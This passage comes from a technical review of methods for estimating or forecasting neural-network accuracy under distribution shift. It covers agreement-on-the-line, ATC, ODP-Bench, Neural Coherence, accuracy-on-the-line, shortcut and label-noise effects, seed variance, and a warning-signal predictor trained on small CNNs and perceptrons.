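over all pairs of networks. Then put a network's ID accuracy into the same formula to estimate its OOD accuracy. Suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.2, and the network's ID accuracy is 93.3%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, the rescaled OOD accuracy is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, which corresponds to 84.1%. Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S.

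**The fuller version.** ALine-S gives any two networks with equal ID accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them disagrees with all the others on the target. ALine-D also uses each network's own agreements. For networks h and h′, it sets the average of their rescaled OOD accuracies equal to

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a·(average rescaled ID accuracy − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)).

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so 10 networks give 45 equations for 10 unknown accuracies, and least squares finds the best fit. The method needs at least three networks.

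The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points. "Plain agreement" uses the OOD agreement of two networks as the estimate of their accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are attempts to recreate the original test sets with newly collected images. RxRx1 has microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, and iWildCam has wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain agreement |
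|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D did worst on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. The R squared for agreement was 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam, but at least 0.97 on the six other shifts for which Baek and colleagues report it. Scattered agreement is therefore a reason to distrust ALine-D's estimate, and users can check for it without target labels, whereas ATC has no comparable check.

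The check relies on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed in neural networks, and the impossibility result shows that this regularity can't always hold. If the new hospital defined "tumour" differently, the images and the networks' answers would stay the same, so the agreements would still lie on the same line, but the accuracies would change.

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that across 2,485 pairs of language models, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models. Shared mistakes don't by themselves make ALine inaccurate, since they also raise agreement on the source data, but they do if the shift makes them more common. This could easily happen if every network in the collection has learned the same shortcut. *Predicting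 the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models and reports that accuracy also fails to follow a line on some text shifts.

### Checkpoints of a single run

Baek and colleagues also tried ALine-D on checkpoints from a single training run, because someone monitoring one run may not have dozens of other networks to compare it with. They saved a ResNet-18's predictions every five epochs during training on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50's every epoch during training on ImageNet. They then used every pair of checkpoints to fit the line. The mean absolute error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for collections of separate networks.

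This is a direct alternative to a warning signal from the training trajectory. It requires little beyond running each checkpoint on the unlabelled images, and it estimates OOD accuracy throughout the run. But Baek and colleagues tested it on two mild shifts where ID and OOD accuracy follow a line. A warning signal is meant to catch cases where ID accuracy holds or rises while OOD accuracy falls, and in those cases the checkpoints leave the line. With a positive slope, ALine-S can't show such a fall, because its estimate rises whenever ID accuracy does. ALine-D might, if the later checkpoints also begin to disagree with the earlier ones on the target.

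### Results on more shifts

Later tests on a wider range of shifts make these methods look less reliable. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, it calculated the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual accuracy across networks, including those with different architectures. The last column below counts the estimators with a correlation above 0.7.

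| Shift | ATC | Agreement-on-the-line | Estimators above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

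Corruptions, which earlier studies used most, are among the easiest shifts. The three datasets at the bottom each test networks on a group for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In Waterbirds, for example, the network has to recognize waterbirds against land after training mostly on waterbirds against water. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, agreement-on-the-line tended to rank the worse networks higher.

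Yu and colleagues suggest that confident errors are the cause. Most blond people in the CelebA training photographs are women, and networks trained on them tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. To check whether small groups are hard in themselves, the researchers tested five estimators on single categories of another dataset, where no strong shortcut was involved. Average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, although there were only 30 networks for each of the three shortcut datasets.

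ImageNet-A is the closest of these datasets to a shift chosen by an adversary, because its collectors kept photographs that a strong network of the time had misclassified. Only one estimator had a correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet-A. It measures whether a network's answers stay the same when the image is slightly altered.

A network trained on unbalanced data is often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single ATC threshold suits neither. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, choose a separate threshold for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks, this reduced ATC's mean absolute error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. They mainly consider differences in how images were acquired, such as a new scanner or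 clinic. In a harsher test with only the two rarest classes in the target, class-specific settings reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also reports, for radar, that ATC can be badly biased when a shift changes how scores relate to errors. A similar problem appears when people use a confidence threshold to decide which of a language model's answers to accept. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), 95% of the answers above a fixed threshold were correct on familiar datasets and 88% on new ones. The model also answered fewer questions correctly on the new datasets, and the study could not separate the effect of this lower accuracy from that of a change in how scores relate to errors.

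### Choosing a checkpoint with five images

All the methods so far estimate accuracy or rank networks by it. *Neural Coherence* addresses the narrower problem of finding the checkpoint in a training run that works best on the target. Source validation accuracy can keep rising after target accuracy has peaked, so the checkpoint that scores best on source data may come too late in training.

At each checkpoint, the method runs the network on the source validation images and on as few as five unlabelled target images. It summarises each layer's activations, which are the outputs of its units, with four averages, such as the mean activation and the mean squared activation. For every layer and every average, this produces one curve over training time for the source and another for the target.

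The method then looks for the checkpoint at which the two curves stop moving together. For each candidate checkpoint, it calculates the correlation between the curves separately before and after that point, multiplies each correlation by the length of its interval, and subtracts the later value from the earlier one. The difference is largest if the curves moved in the same direction up to that checkpoint and in opposite directions afterwards. In deep networks, the method calculates a stopping time for each layer and averages them, giving more weight to layers whose curves diverge strongly.

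This assumes that target loss falls and then rises, reaching its minimum no later than source loss does. It also assumes that a change of direction in the activations marks a change in accuracy, and the only evidence for that is experimental.

In the main experiments, *Neural Coherence* selects checkpoints of ConvNeXt-L, an image network with about 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, the selected checkpoints averaged 36.34% accuracy, compared with 35.75% for selection by source validation and 37.72% for the best checkpoint in the run. On food photographs, after training a new output layer, the three figures were 43.80%, 41.72% and 44.45%. Where source validation picked the best checkpoint, the method lost at most 0.34 points across four datasets.

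The method also did better with one unlabelled image than direct testing did with 20 labelled ones. Direct testing on 20 images is a weak baseline, though, because an accuracy near 35% measured on so few has a standard error of about 11 points, far more than the differences between good checkpoints. Source validation is a more useful comparison, and the method beat it by 0.2 to 2.1 points in the four cases where improvement was possible.

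*Neural Coherence* comes close to detecting a fall in OOD accuracy during training, but only in hindsight, because it needs the part of the run after the peak to detect that the curves diverge. It also does not estimate the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, so it can pick the best checkpoint of a run in which all of them are bad.

### What each kind of access buys

With an unlabelled sample from a known target, a developer can estimate a network's current accuracy on that target and repeat the estimate at every checkpoint. For corruptions and re-collected test sets, the estimate is often off by one to four points. A source-only flag would have to do better than that to be worth using on the same target. Studies that propose such a flag should compare it with ATC or ALine-D if they have target images.

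A few labels can give a better estimate of accuracy than a large unlabelled sample when a shortcut the network relies on may no longer work. At a true accuracy of 70%, the 100-image test considered earlier is off by about 3.7 points on average, compared with 5.47 points for ALine-D and 11.93 for ATC on Camelyon17. The test works without assumptions about the shift if the 100 images are a random sample of the target.

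Neither option is available until target data exist. The developer of a tumour classifier, for example, may not know which hospitals will buy it, and may want to stop a bad run before it finishes. At that stage the developer has only source-side signals, which can support at most a conditional warning that similar runs have usually failed under this family of shifts.

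## How much accuracy under shift follows from ordinary accuracy

A developer with no target data still knows the network's accuracy on held-out source data. For many shifts, this number alone closely predicts OOD accuracy, so a warning signal from training is useful only if it improves on that prediction.

### Thousands of models on a line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested the models on ID and shifted data and plotted one accuracy against the other, after applying Φ⁻¹ to both. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

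Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Statisticians call this rescaling the *probit transform*. It makes the step from 98% to 99% about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The lines fit much less closely without it.

The table gives the R squared of the fitted line for some of the shifts. The CINIC-10 images show the CIFAR-10 classes but come from ImageNet. The satellite test uses images from later years, and each model's score is its accuracy on its worst region.

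| Training data | Shifted data | R squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
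| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the models' size and regularization, trained them on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, and tested them after every epoch. These changes altered the models' accuracy but kept them on the line for CIFAR-10.2 (R squared 0.99). The same held on several other shifts, including fog and the satellite images. On such shifts, a network's OOD accuracy rises throughout training as long as its ID accuracy does, so there would be almost no future falls to warn of.

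### The part that ordinary accuracy leaves over

Suppose the line for some shift has slope 1 and intercept −0.5. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a rescaled accuracy of 1.645. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.145, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.4%. A network with 90% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy of 78.3%.

Now suppose both networks actually get 80% on the target:

| ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Residual |
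|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.4% | 80% | −7.4 points |
| 90% | 78.3% | 80% | +1.7 points |

The last column is *residual robustness*, the network's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected from its ID accuracy. Other researchers call the distance above the line *effective robustness*. The first network is the one a flag should catch, since its OOD accuracy is about seven points lower than expected from its ID accuracy.

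The difference between ID and OOD accuracy is a poor substitute for the residual. Two networks exactly on this line, with ID accuracies of 95% and 90%, have differences of 7.6 and 11.7 points. Ranking them by that difference would make the second look less robust, although both have the OOD accuracy the line predicts.

A signal can also correlate strongly with OOD accuracy without adding anything to a prediction from ID accuracy. If networks that learn quickly end up with higher ID accuracy, training speed will predict OOD accuracy on any shift where ID and OOD accuracy fall close to a line. But ID accuracy already contains that information and can be measured at the end of training. The fair comparison for a signal measured earlier is a forecast of final ID accuracy, such as one from Baker's regression, converted into OOD accuracy using the line.

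### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simple model with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its rescaled accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

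Let the shift move the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiply the standard deviation by γ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on θ·Δ/‖θ‖, the component of the shift along the classifier's weights. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this component is typically about 1/√d. For a small colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is 0.018, so every classifier stays close to the line.

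This pattern depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to break it. The disappearance of a shortcut should break it too, because the shift is then along a direction that some classifiers weight much more heavily than others.

The model assumes linear classifiers and Gaussian data, unlike real networks and photographs, but it did explain one exception. It predicts a line only if the shift leaves the pattern of correlations between pixels unchanged, apart from its overall scale. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes that pattern because it is added to each pixel independently. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, the R squared was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations as the images.

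### Shifts with a weak line or none

Gaussian noise was among the CIFAR-10 corruptions with the weakest linear fit between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. For every corruption, the fit was closer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why. A weak fit on small images may therefore be a poor guide to the fit on larger ones.

The tumour dataset Camelyon17 showed no clear linear relation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital. Models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so luck in a single run can't be the whole cause. Strong data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Pretraining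 on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation.

Pretraining can also put networks on a different line. This happened with the wildlife photographs, where the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used in fine-tuning also affected the relation. But on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. Fitting one line to a mix of pretrained and from-scratch networks may therefore leave residuals that mainly reflect which networks were pretrained. A signal could predict those residuals just by detecting pretraining, which the developer already knows about.

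### When better networks do worse

ID accuracy and accuracy under shift can be linearly related even when networks use a shortcut. For example, a set of networks might classify some pictures by the background and the rest by the animal's shape. Shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 95% of the time in the source data. If a network uses the background for a share s of the pictures, its ID accuracy is 0.80 + 0.15s, so the networks that rely most on the shortcut have the highest ID accuracy.

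If the background is right 90% of the time in the target, OOD accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10s, and the same networks are still the best. If it is right 50% of the time, OOD accuracy is 0.80 − 0.30s and the order reverses, as it does whenever the background is right less often than shape. Networks that rely heavily on a shortcut can therefore still fit a rising line well, as long as the shortcut remains useful in the target.

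Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use a more general version of this argument to criticize popular OOD datasets. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become weak enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also audit leading OOD datasets and find that most still show accuracy on the line. Those datasets are therefore poor tests of a flag for shortcut use, because a network that relies on a shortcut may still do well on them.

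Accuracy on the line is still useful when a developer's real target resembles one of these datasets, because the network with the highest ID accuracy is then the right choice for average accuracy on that target. But we can't tell from counting benchmarks how often deployed networks encounter shifts where relying on a shortcut causes errors.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, used the same digit task as Monin but coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They then mislabelled some of the training digits and trained small networks until they fitted every label. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, networks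 with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

The second experiment used satellite images in 30 classes, with an artificial link between class and region. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, applying label noise to some of the training sets with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy was negative. Among networks trained on clean labels it was positive, so the regional shortcut alone was not enough to make the relation negative. The relation was also positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because they were smaller, more strongly regularized or stopped earlier.

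The proposed explanation is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using incidental details of the example, which Sanyal and colleagues call *nuisance features*. They analyse these features in a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a weight of at least τ to each of k nuisance features, and a shift changes these features by an average of γ in the direction opposite to the weights. For one of the two classes, the shift then reduces the score by at least kτγ on average, while the random part of the change grows only in proportion to √k. If k is large and the scores were not far above zero before the shift, the classifier mislabels most of that class.

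In simulations with label noise, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. A dataset ten times as large, with the same rate of labelling errors, has ten times as many wrong labels for the network to memorize.

Memorizing wrong labels is one of the few known causes of lower OOD accuracy that could be visible in the training record. If a developer knows that about 10% of the labels are wrong, training accuracy well above 90% means that the network has begun to memorize them. But the developer needs an estimate of the error rate, and the satellite experiment had far more label noise than most carefully labelled datasets.

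### What an average over the target can hide

Overall OOD accuracy can be linearly related to ID accuracy even if accuracy on a large part of the target data is not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimization procedure to select a subset of a given size that minimized the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They calculated the final correlation on other models to check that the result didn't depend on the models used to find the subset.

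The largest effect came from chest X-rays. The networks classified scans by whether they showed a medical finding, and the target scans came from a hospital system not used in training. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 target scans, but −0.60 over a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.89 on the 6,122 wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of them. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the pictures left out showed more centred bobcats in daylight. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered up to 47% of a dataset of online comments, and 27% and 41% of the images from two Camelyon17 hospitals. They covered only 6% of the sketches used to test networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

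The correlation remained strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using some families of architectures and tested it on others, the effect changed in strength but did not disappear. They conclude that shortcuts cause the negative correlations and that averaging hides these correlations.

The pattern looks solid, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The procedure selects examples on which better models do worse, and it would select some of these whatever the reason. If a scan has the wrong label, for example, a better network will contradict that label more often and so appear to do worse. Comparing the selected examples with the most misclassified ones may not rule this out, because when nearly all models fail on an example, there is little variation to correlate. The selected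 scans did differ in content, since one group of conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of them but 61% of the whole set. Using language models to describe what the selected photographs had in common did not give consistent results.

A flag for networks that will fail under shift has to specify which data their accuracy is averaged over. Averaged over all of a new hospital's scans, a network's accuracy can be exactly what the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy, which makes its residual robustness zero, while the network still does worse than a less accurate one on most of those scans.

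### Runs that differ only by seed

The collections above mix architectures and training procedures. But developers often choose between runs of the same pipeline that differ only in random seed, and it is unclear how much variation between those runs there is for a flag to predict.

Part of the variation in accuracy between seeds is noise from the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of their advantage was specific to the test images in the first half.

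To estimate the real differences, Jordan first calculates how much the runs would vary if each one made its errors independently on different images. Let e_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n the number of test images. Then

variance from independent errors = (1/n²) Σ_i e_i(1 − e_i).

Subtracting the variance due to independent errors from the observed variance, and multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. For the 64-epoch runs, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors accounted for 0.145. Subtracting the squares of these leaves a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 0.03 points. For runs with only 4 epochs of training, it was 0.52 points.

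Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and applied the same correction for test-set noise. The corrected standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on sketches of the ImageNet classes. All three clearly shifted test sets had at least six times the variance of ImageNetV2. The choice of seed therefore does affect accuracy more under shift, though Jordan does not know why.

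The accuracy of D'Amour's copies of ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated images also varied too much to be noise. The standard deviation was 2.4 points, while independent errors on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18. On brightened images, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, and independent errors could produce up to 0.22, so the real variation may be only about 0.2 points.

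These figures limit what a flag could achieve. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect flag that always picked the best run would therefore gain about 4.5 points over the average run on the pixelated images, but only about half a point on Jordan's sketches. A study on the sketches would need a very large target test set. With 2,000 images, test noise alone could have a standard deviation of about one point, four times that of the real differences between the networks.

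Miller found a very strong relation between ID and OOD accuracy and D'Amour a weak one, but both can be right because the strength of the relation depends on how much ID accuracy varies among the networks compared. Suppose networks scatter around the earlier line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the rescaled axis, or about one point at 87% OOD accuracy. In a varied collection whose rescaled ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, the R squared is 0.99. Among seeds of one pipeline with a mean ID accuracy of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or about 0.01 on the rescaled axis, the same scatter gives an R squared of only 0.04.

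Jordan's correction assumes that the test images are independent draws from the target distribution. This is a problem for medical data such as Camelyon17, where many patches come from the same slides and all the test patches come from one hospital. A run that happens to do badly on one slide will misclassify many patches at once. The correction would count that as a real difference in quality, although it might disappear with other patients. Miller and colleagues found support for this concern in an artificial version of CIFAR-10, where filling the test set with altered copies of a few images increased the spread in OOD accuracy much more than doing the same to the training set.

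Runs with different seeds sometimes differ in accuracy on familiar data too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize when two sentences have the same meaning. The real standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, which is known to be unstable in fine-tuning. Ordinary validation data can identify the larger model's bad runs, so detecting them doesn't require a separate flag.

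### Using an ID forecast to choose networks for the target

When OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a clear line, a forecast that ranks networks by ID accuracy also ranks them by OOD accuracy, without refitting. Neural capacitance, for instance, ranked fine-tuned ImageNet networks well by their accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such networks lie on the usual line between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, so the same forecast would probably rank them well on CIFAR-10.2 too, although nobody appears to have tested this.

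Forecasting the OOD accuracy itself is harder, because converting ID accuracy to OOD accuracy enlarges errors. On the example line, overestimating ID accuracy by one point near 95% means overestimating OOD accuracy by about two points. The slope and intercept must also be estimated, either from past networks' results on labelled target data or from agreement between networks on unlabelled data.

When networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to be less accurate under shift, a better forecast of ID accuracy leads to worse choices between networks. On the selected chest X-rays, a developer who accurately forecast ID accuracy and stopped training all but the highest-ranked networks would tend to keep those that do worse under shift. Source data can't show whether the relationship is reversed in this way. Results on earlier targets can help, since Miller and colleagues argue that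 a linear relationship between ID and shifted accuracy on one shift makes one likely on similar shifts, but a subgroup can still show the opposite trend.

A study of a training signal should therefore report how well the signal predicts the residual, or how much it improves on a prediction from ID accuracy alone. The choice of shift largely determines what such a study can find. On CIFAR-10.2 there is almost no residual to predict, while on Camelyon17, networks with the same ID accuracy can differ by 45 points in accuracy under shift.

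## Warning signals recorded during training

Using very small networks and one artificial shortcut, Monin tested whether quantities logged at every step could show that a network was about to lose accuracy on images without the shortcut. This is the most direct test so far of a warning signal from the training record.

### Forecasting a fall in accuracy

The task is the digit problem introduced earlier, in which a coloured corner pixel reveals the label of every training image. The main network is a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. It has two layers of three filters each, a hidden layer of four units and two outputs. Monin first checked that this network could reach at least 95% accuracy on digits without the pixel, so the later failures don't come from a lack of capacity.

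Monin then trained many copies that differed only in their random seed, for up to 12,000 steps with 50 images per step. In many runs, accuracy on the source images and on the clean images (those without the pixel) rose together for hundreds of steps before clean accuracy collapsed. In others, a gap between the two accuracies opened almost at once or never opened, and some networks learned almost nothing.

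At each step, the predictor forecasts whether a lasting gap of more than five points will begin within the next 200 steps. Its inputs summarize the last 100 steps of the nine logged quantities, which cover loss, accuracy, gradients, weights, confidence and entropy. For each quantity, the inputs are the latest value, the mean, the standard deviation and the slope.

This gives 36 numbers, which a logistic regression combines into a probability:

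p(t) = σ(w·x(t) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x(t) is the list of 36 numbers after standardization, and w is the list of their fitted weights. The predictor issues a warning when p(t) is above 0.5. The formula is too simple to express a rule such as "rising confidence is dangerous only while the network's weights are growing".

Monin used runs that degraded after at least 500 steps to fit and test the predictor. From each run, Monin took windows from the last 200 steps before degradation as positive examples and an equal number of earlier windows as negative examples, so a predictor that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Because neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 steps, Monin used all the windows from a run either for fitting or for testing.

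### Results on the convolutional networks

The predictor was right for 74% of the windows from 114 held-out runs. It did almost as well on two more sets of CNNs, with 28 and 88 degrading runs, that Monin trained separately.

| Inputs | Held-out runs | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, four summaries | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| All nine, mean only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
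| All nine, latest value only | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without loss and accuracy | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The recent history matters even more for false alarms. In runs that never degraded, the predictor flagged an average of 3% of the windows when it used all four summaries, 9% to 13% when it used only the means, and 75% to 82% when it used only the latest values. Even a 3% rate produces many false alarms in a long run. A 12,000-step run that never degrades has about 11,700 windows that count, so the predictor would flag about 350 of them.

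A predictor that received only the step number scored 0.50, which may understate how well the step number predicts degradation. Only 40% to 45% of the degrading runs had data 800 steps before degradation, so more than half must have degraded before about step 900. A logistic regression on the step number can only divide training into "before" and "after" some step. If the late runs move that step well past 900, every early run falls entirely before it and contributes a score of 0.50.

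A better-placed dividing step could score higher. Suppose the early degradations were spread evenly between steps 500 and 900, and the "no" windows came from the 200 steps just before the "yes" windows. A rule that warns at every step after 500 would then score about 0.64, but it would also flag nearly all of every sound run. The predictor that uses only the latest values performs similarly, so it may do little more than measure how far training has progressed. The full predictor scores higher and flags less of the sound runs, so time alone does not explain its result.

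It is harder to rule out that the predictor relies on ordinary accuracy. Because the network is so small, it reaches only about 95% accuracy on plain digits, and a training accuracy close to 100% would suggest that it is using the pixel. Accuracy on one batch of 50 images is noisy, but the mean over 100 batches has a standard error of at most 0.7 points, so the predictor could follow source accuracy closely.

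When Monin removed loss and accuracy from the inputs, the scores fell by only three or four points. But the remaining inputs still carry information about the loss, because confidence and entropy come from the same output probabilities and gradients usually shrink as the loss does. Monin did not report a comparison with a predictor that uses only loss and accuracy. If that predictor also scored about 0.74, the other seven quantities would add nothing to what developers already watch.

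### From a convolutional network to a perceptron

Monin then applied the fitted predictor, unchanged, to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit is connected to every unit of the previous layer. The MLP had hidden layers of four and two units. A gap appeared in all 49 test runs, usually because source accuracy climbed while clean accuracy did not. In the CNN, by contrast, clean accuracy typically collapsed.

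| Inputs | CNN, held-out runs | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, four summaries | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| All nine, mean only | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Step number only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Confidence and entropy did almost as well on the perceptron as on the CNN. Monin points out that they have the same meaning in both networks. A confidence of 0.9 is a probability of 0.9 in either one, while the size of the gradient depends on the number of weights and how they are connected. Going by the layer sizes, the CNN has about 500 weights and the perceptron more than 9,000.

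The score of 0.38 for weights and gradients is worse than guessing, and a difference in scale alone would not explain it. If the perceptron's weights were just much larger than the CNN's, the predictor would tend to give the same answer at every step and score 0.50. A score of 0.38 means that it issued more warnings in the earlier windows than in the later ones, where degradation was near. At least some of the patterns that preceded degradation in the CNN must therefore have been reversed in the perceptron.

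The difference between the two kinds of degradation could plausibly explain this. A network whose source accuracy is climbing is still learning quickly, while a CNN just before its collapse may already fit the source data fairly well. Weights and gradients could easily change differently in the two cases, though Monin did not test this explanation.

Reversing the predictor's answers would give a score of 0.62 on these runs. But a developer would have to test some perceptrons on clean images to know that the answers need reversing, and could then fit a new predictor instead. A developer who used the original predictor would do worse than chance and could not tell this from the source data. The reversed signals probably also explain why the full predictor did worse on the perceptron than confidence and entropy alone.

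### How precise the scores are

The test sets contain thousands of windows, but windows from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. The score is better understood as the average of the runs' accuracies. Its standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their accuracies.

Monin doesn't report s, but it has an upper limit. For numbers between 0 and 1 with mean p, the standard deviation is at most about √(p(1 − p)). The widest reasonable 95% interval is therefore

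p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Predictor and test runs | Score | Runs | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantities, held-out CNNs | 0.74 | 114 | 0.66–0.82 |
| All quantities, all three CNN sets | 0.73 | 230 | 0.67–0.78 |
| All quantities, perceptron | 0.58 | 49 | 0.44–0.72 |
| Confidence and entropy, perceptron | 0.65 | 49 | 0.52–0.78 |
| Weights and gradients, perceptron | 0.38 | 49 | 0.24–0.52 |

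The real intervals are probably narrower, because the widest one assumes that the predictor gets each run either entirely right or entirely wrong. If s were 0.25, the margin for the perceptron would be 7 points, which would put the score for confidence and entropy between 0.58 and 0.72 and the score for weights and gradients between 0.31 and 0.45.

The signal in the CNNs is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The transfer of confidence and entropy is probably real too, but the evidence is much weaker. Monin also tried four sets of signals on the perceptron, and the best of four scores tends to be a little too high.

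### What the choice of runs leaves out

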